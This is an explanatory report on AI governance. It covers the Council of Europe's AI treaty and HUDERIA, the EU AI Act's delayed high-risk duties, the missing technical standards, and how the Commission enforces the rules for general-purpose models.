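Reliability, the principle closest to safety, has some of the weakest wording. A government must ensure accountability but need only promote reliability.

Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet the treaty's requirements need not pass new ones. According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count. This flexibility is reasonable for a country with strong laws on discrimination and data protection, but a government could also ratify the treaty, declare its existing rules sufficient and change nothing.

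The duties on remedies are more concrete. If a city's housing office used an AI system to rank applicants for social housing, the government would have to make sure that the office documents the system and its use, and that an applicant with a low ranking can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. However, the duty to provide remedies applies only as far as the country's other international obligations already require them, and it must fit the country's legal system. The office would have to share its documentation with the applicant only "where appropriate and applicable".

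The treaty requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These measures should reflect the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they should also include consulting the people affected and testing a system before its first use. The treaty itself bans no use of AI, but each party must assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. By contrast, UNESCO's voluntary recommendation explicitly rules out social scoring and mass surveillance.

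Once the treaty is in force, government representatives will meet in a Conference of the Parties to follow up on implementation. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or rule on an applicant's complaint.

Independent checks would have to come from within each country. Every party must set up or designate at least one impartial body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. People in the Council's member states can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights rather than the AI treaty.

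### The clause on private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It would cover the housing office and a contractor that ranked applicants for it. If a private letting agency used the same software to choose tenants, the government would still have to address the risks under Article 3(1)(b), but it could do so either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

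The explanatory report sets a low minimum for these other measures. A government must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may use voluntary measures instead of legislation. For the letting agency, an industry code of conduct might be enough. The drafters expected governments that choose this option to develop their approach over time.

Governments have to declare their choice when they sign or when they ratify, and can change it later. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, showed three declarations in October 2026:

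| Signatory | Declaration | What it would mean for the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (September 2024) | Will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies | The same standards as for the housing office |
| Ukraine (May 2025) | Will take "other appropriate measures" | Depends on the measures, which the declaration does not name |
| EU (May 2026) | Will apply the principles and obligations to private companies through its AI Act; other EU law may contribute | Whatever duties EU law already imposes |

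Norway's declaration is the simplest and the strongest, though Norway has not ratified the treaty. Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the wording of the clause. That seems to satisfy the treaty, but a Ukrainian tenant could not tell from the declaration what protection to expect.

The EU's declaration resembles Norway's but commits the EU to less. Under the decision approving ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU will implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. If those laws require little of the letting agency, the treaty will add nothing. The declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, so it may not cover a European company that builds a system only for export.

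### National security, defence and research

The treaty has three exemptions, each with different limits.

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. If the police used facial recognition to find a burglar, the treaty would apply, but if an intelligence service used the same software to find a spy, the party would not have to apply it. The treaty does not define national security, so its application to cases in between, such as the surveillance of a protest, is less clear.

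The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters based this exemption on the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

The treaty exempts research and development until a system becomes available for use, at which point the system must in principle comply. The exemption doesn't cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university could train a housing model on invented applicants without the treaty applying. If it tested the model on real applications and the results affected who got a flat, the exemption would probably no longer hold.

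### HUDERIA, step by step

To help with the duty to manage risks, the Council of Europe has produced an assessment method called HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment. It developed from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In that proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), teams work through 20 prompts about possible harms, grouped by principle. Under human dignity, for example, they consider whether a system could humiliate people or deceive them by seeming human.

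The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is meant for both public bodies and companies. The housing office might use it like this:

1. A team with technical and non-technical members describes the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect.
2. The team looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as past discrimination in the housing records, technical limits of the model or poorly trained staff.
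3. It lists the rights that the system could affect and makes a first estimate of the risk to each.
4. It decides whether the risks justify a fuller assessment, and whether to use the system at all. The "zero questions" at this point include whether the existing waiting list would do the job better.
5. Where appropriate, it consults the people affected, after considering how its members' own backgrounds may limit what they notice.
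6. It assesses each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected and for how long, how far it can be undone, and its probability.
7. It draws up a plan to reduce the harms and, where appropriate, gives people access to a remedy.
8. It repeats the review when the system or its surroundings change.

The zero questions are a strength, because a team that has already bought a system is less likely to ask whether it needed one. The stage on undoing harm is also useful, because some harm can't be fully undone. The office can offer a wrongly rejected family another flat, but the family may already have spent a winter in a shelter.

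Under HUDERIA, the team decides how to combine its ratings, and its choice can change the result. Suppose the team rates both seriousness and the number of people affected from 1 to 4. Wrongly refusing homes to a few disabled applicants might score 4 for seriousness and 1 for numbers, while a short delay for nearly everyone might score 1 for seriousness and 4 for numbers. If the team multiplies the ratings, both harms score 4. If it ranks harms by seriousness first, the refusals come before the delay. No single formula would suit every system, but an office that wanted to play down the refusals could choose to multiply.

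The HUDERIA method is not binding, even on countries that ratify the treaty. They must meet the treaty's requirements on risk management, but can do so with all or part of HUDERIA, or with another method. An organisation that uses HUDERIA does not have to submit the result to anyone, so it is a self-assessment unless a government adds an outside check.

It was also unfinished when the Council published it in April 2026. The detailed supporting materials covered the method only up to the decision in step four. A Council committee was due later that year to produce the materials on consulting people and dividing responsibilities.

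There is little evidence of how HUDERIA works in practice. The Council launched a training academy and an online platform for it in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* mentions pilots that were expected to inform an update in early 2026. The Council does not appear to have published the results of these pilots, so it is unclear whether the method finds harms that a team would otherwise miss.

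### Two ratifications out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

Five days later, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify the treaty and the first member state to do so (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The treaty required it to declare its choice on private companies by then, but the short notice does not give that choice. The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratification.

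Three more signatories therefore have to ratify, at least two of them member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all three ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would not be due until 2029.

The remaining member-state ratifications will probably have to come from outside the EU, because none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, although all belong to the Council of Europe. Fourteen other member states, including San Marino and the United Kingdom, have signed but not ratified.

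Some websites wrongly describe the treaty as already in force. *EU Global AI Treaty Enforcement* (2026) gives the date as 15 March 2026, two months before the EU ratified it. The European Parliament had consented only that week, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *EU Global AI Treaty Enforcement* also presents fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover as a way to enforce the treaty, but those fines come from the AI Act, and the treaty contains none.

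### A weaker text for a wider membership

Civil society groups and data-protection bodies have argued that negotiators weakened the treaty to keep the support of non-European states. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico, took part in the talks as observers. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also observed the talks, and the EU's delegation included staff from its data protection supervisor.

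The clause on private companies is the best evidence for the criticism, since it lets a government avoid applying the treaty's principles to most of the companies that build and sell AI. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the context of the treaty's negotiation affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for ratification, has urged governments to commit to including the private sector in full.

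Earlier drafts also suggest the text became looser. The version in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) required measures in each party's "domestic legal system", whereas the final treaty accepts "legislative, administrative or other measures". A later draft, in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, had a bracketed passage in its preamble about promoting explainability, human oversight and technical robustness. Brackets usually mean negotiators had not agreed on the text, and the passage is missing from the final preamble. The treaty's articles still cover oversight and reliability, but not explainability. The drafts don't show which governments wanted these changes.

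The main reply is that a treaty with modest duties and many members can achieve more than a strict one that only Europeans join. Much of the AI that Europeans use comes from the United States, so American participation would be valuable. Irish Tech News reported that when the treaty opened for signature, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach" and hoped that ratifications would follow quickly.

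So far, the ratification record does not support this reply. Five of the eleven observer states have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none has ratified in more than two years. The United States signed under President Biden, and is unlikely to ratify soon because the Trump administration has since rejected attempts by international bodies to assert control over AI. The other four may just be slow, as the EU took 20 months.

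European governments can also use the flexible clause. Ukraine, a member of the Council of Europe, is the only signatory known to have chosen "other appropriate measures".

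## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. For AI that could seriously harm people's safety or rights, it turns much of what the 2019 ethics guidelines recommended into legal duties, with fines for breaking them. The main duties were to start in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were not ready. The EU also relies on the Act to carry out the Council of Europe's treaty, so the delay affects that too.

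### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. These bans are the kind of "red lines" that the EU's expert group left out of its guidelines.

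Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if they meet a long list of duties. At the next level down, the duties mainly concern openness, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. The Act places few or no new duties on most other AI, such as spam filters. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

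| | Product route | Listed-use route |
|---|---|---|
| When a system is high-risk | It is a safety component of a product under certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment | Its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement |
| Example | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Software that sorts CVs |
| Original start of the duties | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
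| New start | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The Omnibus narrowed the product route. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's machinery law instead.

A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because it profiles people and the Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, makes this judgement itself, documents it and enters the system in an EU database. Authorities can request the document, but nobody has to approve it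 before the product goes on sale.

### What the maker of a CV-screening tool must do

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Once the rules apply, Articles 9 to 15 and 17 would require the following:

| Article | Duty | What it might mean for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Notice that the tool marks down career breaks, which could disadvantage mothers |
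| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether the past hires in the training data were mostly men |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Describe the design, the data and the test results |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | Record when the tool produced each ranking |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | Explain for which jobs and languages the tool works |
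| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let a recruiter overrule the ranking |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure the tool's accuracy and state it in the instructions |
| 17 | Run a quality management system that covers these duties | Decide who tests each new version and who handles complaints |

This is stricter than the expert group's checklist. For example, Article 10 requires the company to look for bias and act on it. But the Act does not specify which of the conflicting definitions of fairness to use, so the company would still have to decide, within discrimination law, whether to favour equal selection rates across groups or interviewing every qualified applicant.

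A company can hardly test whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The Act permits their use for finding and correcting bias, on conditions set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus. The company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, protect the sensitive data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended the permission to employers and other deployers, the organisations that use a system, though it does not oblige them to look for bias.

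Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and their quality management can be proportionate to their size.

### Who checks the provider

Before selling the tool, the company has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the tool meets the requirements. For a CV tool, the company does this assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system and documentation, signs a declaration that the tool complies, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

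Outside checks are carried out by notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to assess products. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can currently require such a check, so nobody outside the company has to examine software that decides who gets a job interview. Many products with built-in AI, including medical devices, need an outside check under their own safety laws, so a notified body may examine the AI in a surgical robot before it goes on sale.

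A false answer is still riskier under the Act than on a voluntary checklist. The company must keep its documentation for ten years and give it to the national market surveillance authority on request. The authority can order the company to fix or withdraw the tool. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two is the maximum.

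The company must also monitor the tool after the sale. It generally has 15 days to report serious incidents to the authority, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company assesses this monitoring itself too, and much of it depends on information from customers. If employers never compare low-ranked applicants with high-ranked ones, the company may not learn that the tool has been rejecting good candidates. A substantial change to the tool requires a new conformity assessment.

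### What the employer must do

An employer that uses the tool must follow the instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign someone with the right training and authority to oversee the tool. It must inform employees' representatives before using high-risk AI on staff, and tell applicants that AI is helping to make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and, if the decision significantly affected them, request an explanation of the tool's role in it.

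The employer judges its own compliance with these duties unless an authority investigates. Human oversight is probably the easiest duty to meet on paper. A recruiter who has the power to overrule the tool's ranking may still accept it unchanged when there are 300 applications to process by Friday.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but most private employers would not.

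The council would describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff would oversee the tool, and what the council would do if something went wrong. It would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This makes the assessment easier to inspect than UNESCO's voluntary questionnaire for officials who buy AI, but the council still writes the answers and the authority does not have to approve them.

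In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, developed the template with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to turn into an online tool. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, which should save the council some repetition.

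*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's separate method for EU-funded researchers. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. They don't use numerical scores or average across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't cancel out a high risk of discrimination. HUDERIA leaves this choice to the team.

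### Turning "appropriate" into a test

Article 15 gives no figure for an "appropriate level of accuracy", and it is not obvious what the company should measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate but useless, because it would miss every qualified applicant.

The share of qualified applicants that the tool finds is more informative. Suppose it finds 90 of the 100. If the test cases are typical, the tool's true rate is probably between about 83% and 94% (a 95% confidence interval). If only 20 of the qualified applicants are over 50 and the tool finds 18 of them, that is also 90%, but with so few cases the true rate for older applicants could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. A company that reported only "90% accuracy" might mean any of these three results.

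A technical standard could specify which measure to use, how many test cases are enough, which groups to report separately, and who decides whether an applicant in the test was qualified. An inspector could then repeat the test, and an employer could compare two products. A standard might not set a minimum score, because no single number would suit CV tools, exam marking and surgery. The company might still choose its own target and have to justify it. Other phrases in the Act, such as "sufficiently representative" data, need similar treatment.

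A harmonised standard also has legal effect. The Commission requests it from the European standards organisations and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless an authority shows otherwise.

Without a standard, the company would still have to comply once the rules applied, but it would have to devise its own tests and defend them. Authorities in two countries might disagree about whether the tests were good enough. A large company can pay lawyers and statisticians to prepare for this more easily than a start-up can. The lack of standards also restricts providers of biometric systems, who may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, technical rules that the Commission has written instead. Otherwise they need a notified body.

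The lack of standards also makes it harder for applicants to complain successfully. An authority investigating a complaint would first have to decide what level of accuracy was appropriate, and the company could argue that it had chosen a reasonable one.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its request to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC more than three years ago. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines.

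| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| 30 October 2025 | The first draft, on quality management, goes out for public comment |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt that standard, EN 18286 |
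| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The October 2025 date comes from Longterm Wiki, and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Some accounts date the standard to July 2026 and others to October. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July, but the presumption of conformity depends on its citation in October.

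CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance" and explains that it applies to providers in any sector. The standard is useful, but it covers only the duty in Article 17 to run a quality management system. The maker of the CV tool could follow it and still have no agreed way to show that the tool's accuracy is appropriate. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

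The other standards were still in development in October. EN 18286 took 349 days from public comment to the Official Journal. At that speed, a draft would have to go out for comment by about 18 December 2026 to have legal effect when the listed-use rules start. Companies would then have no time to apply it beforehand. CEN and CENELEC may work faster now that they have done it once.

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

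### Why the work was slow, and who did it

The legislators cite late standards as a reason for the Omnibus but do not explain the delay. The timetable contributed to it. The Commission requested the standards about a year before the Act's text was final, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. After the Act entered into force, they had only about nine months until the first deadline.

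The request was also large, covering ten areas that included risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The new standards have to fit with existing ones for products such as medical devices. Engineers also have long experience of testing whether a lift is safe, but much less of testing whether software respects the right to non-discrimination.

Consultation adds more time because national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries. Germany's DIN (2026) accepted comments on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, until 20 April 2026, almost six months after the European consultation began. Consultation gives small countries and outside groups a chance to object, so skipping it would save time but somewhat reduce the standard's quality and legitimacy.

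Taking part in standards work requires technical knowledge and many hours of meetings, so it is usually easier for companies than for charities. However, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Its participation does not show how much of its advice the committee accepted.

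Outsiders have difficulty finding this out. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because these committees settle questions that the legislators left open. If a standard allowed the maker of the CV tool to report one accuracy figure for all applicants, older applicants would lose information that might have shown discrimination, and no member of parliament would have voted on that rule.

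### The Digital Omnibus

According to the official text of the Omnibus, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. Parliament's own timeline dates the adoption to 29 May, which is probably an error. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 8 July as the date of signature. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

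The Commission originally proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date for each route. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. These dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, were the latest ones in the proposal. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will now apply even if the standards are not ready.

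The delay covers the high-risk duties and leaves most of the Act in place. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a broad pause, because the bans and many other rules already apply.

The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. The maker of the CV tool could therefore release it in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

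Most AI companies update their products often, which will limit the use of this exemption. But a company that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid significant changes, possibly including improvements. The exemption's reach will depend largely on whether authorities count routine retraining on new data as a significant change.

### Authorities, notified bodies and sandboxes

National governments are also late. The Act's provisions on national authorities and notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the European Union cites delays in setting up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements as reasons for the Omnibus. It does not say how many countries were behind. According to Uuk, member states were still exchanging experiences of market surveillance in November 2026 at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate.

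For the CV tool, a missing authority would be more serious than a missing notified body. The company does its own assessment before the sale, so the authority is the first outsider that can test its claims. If a country has nobody with the time and skill to read the documentation, the self-assessment may never be checked.

The AI Office, rather than national authorities, will supervise some systems, including most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform. If the CV tool were part of such a platform, the AI Office would investigate its maker, while national authorities would usually remain responsible for the employers using it. This avoids 27 investigations of one large company, provided the AI Office has enough staff. The Omnibus includes a commitment to give the office adequate resources, but no specific amount.

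The Omnibus includes measures to prevent a shortage of notified bodies for AI in products. Organisations that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the high-risk rules for AI in products start to apply, and can submit a single application where the product law allows it.

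Each country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, its own or shared with other countries, where companies can test new AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. The Omnibus moved the deadline for this from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. If a sandbox opened on that day, the maker of the CV tool would have four months to learn from it before the rules started. Guidance on how to monitor a system after the sale is not due until 2 September 2027.

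Equality bodies and other public institutions that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, they request these from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. This gives the company one point of contact, but an equality body helping a rejected applicant may have to wait for the surveillance authority to act. The equality body can still use any powers it has under other laws. In a Commission survey of these institutions' work, about a fifth reported difficulties such as legal changes affecting their independence or intimidation of their leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026).

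### Was the delay justified?

The European Union justifies the delay by arguing that, without standards and authorities, compliance was proving more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the August 2026 date would have significantly increased costs. EU banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the high-risk list, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

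This argument is convincing for duties such as accuracy testing, because a company that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them when the standard appeared. It is much less convincing for duties that need no standard, such as telling job applicants that software helped to rank them, which an employer can do by adding a sentence to an email. The EU could have started such duties on time, but it postponed them together with the technical ones.

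Critics concerned with fundamental rights object that the delay leaves people without protection they already need. The European Commission's own explanation of the Act supports them. It calls existing law "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring" and gives the example of a person who can't tell whether a hiring decision was unfair. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the CV tool, but a rejected applicant may struggle to use them without knowing that the tool exists or how it works.

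It is uncertain how much protection people lost because of the delay. If the rules had started in August 2026, some authorities could not have enforced them, so applicants would not have gained 16 months of full protection. But careful companies would have started to comply, and the exemption for older systems would have covered fewer products.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus for the opposite reason in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027 that they would have faced in 2026.

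Raposo is largely right that little has changed for the maker of the CV tool, since Articles 9 to 15 still apply to it almost in full. But "cosmetic" is too strong for the Omnibus as a whole, which took most machinery out of the Act's main scheme, reduced paperwork for smaller companies and softened the duty to train staff in AI. It is harder to tell whether the remaining duties are excessive, because no company has yet had to comply with them, so nobody can compare their actual cost with the harm they prevent.

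If most standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will face the high-risk rules without them, a situation the EU considered too costly in 2026. The Commission could then write its own technical specifications, which the Act allows in some circumstances, and providers that followed them would get the same presumption of conformity. Otherwise, the rules would start without most of the standards unless Parliament and the Council amended the Act again to postpone the rules.

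## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and their enforcement

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but left in place the part of the AI Act on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties on providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to do so (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The duties cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

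### Duties on every model, and on the largest

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it. The maker of a CV-screening tool that uses another provider's language model, for example, needs this information because it can hardly describe the tool's limits without knowing the model's. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

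A systemic risk is roughly one that could significantly affect the EU's economy, or harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale, under the definition that Fortune (2025) quotes. Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with such risks four further duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
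- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks and theft.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over it.

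A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does pose such a risk. This flexibility is needed because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold may be as capable as an older one above it.

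Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a later deadline, and their providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how low a risk must be. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

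The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the much longer chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do. It assesses each model for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

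The company normally also has to let independent evaluators test the model. It can skip this if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office judges whether they satisfy the law.

The Code is most precise about serious incidents. The deadlines for a first report run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

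| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone died | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that a draft of the Code let companies decide whether to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Marietje Schaake, a former member who was helping to draft the Code, told Fortune that she welcomed their comments on the law's scope. The final version requires companies to consider such risks when they look for additional ones, but still does not include them among the four that all companies must assess.

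Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, as Christoph reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's second reason has some basis, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators. The first is less convincing, because Meta has to obey the Act whether or not it signs the Code, and without the Code it has less guidance on how to do so. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

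### Why signing does not create a presumption

A provider can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but only following harmonised standards can give it a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points companies to the Code, which it describes as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

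In a dispute, a company that has followed the Code has evidence in its favour, but the Commission can still find that its tests were inadequate. Signing also earns a company greater trust from the Commission, which can take its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

There are good reasons not to rush a standard for general-purpose models. The Code can change faster than a standard, and experts still disagree about how to test the most capable models. For high-risk systems, 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the first standard with legal effect. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a first standard for general-purpose models in mid-2030, when tests designed for the models of 2027 might be of little use.

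### From an information request to a fine

The Commission prefers to begin informally. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, and formal powers as an option when these are not enough. Christoph explains how those powers escalate:

| Power | Legal basis | What the Commission can do |
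|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 | Demand documents such as test results and reports on models |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, if the information is insufficient or its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk |
| Measures | Article 93 | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

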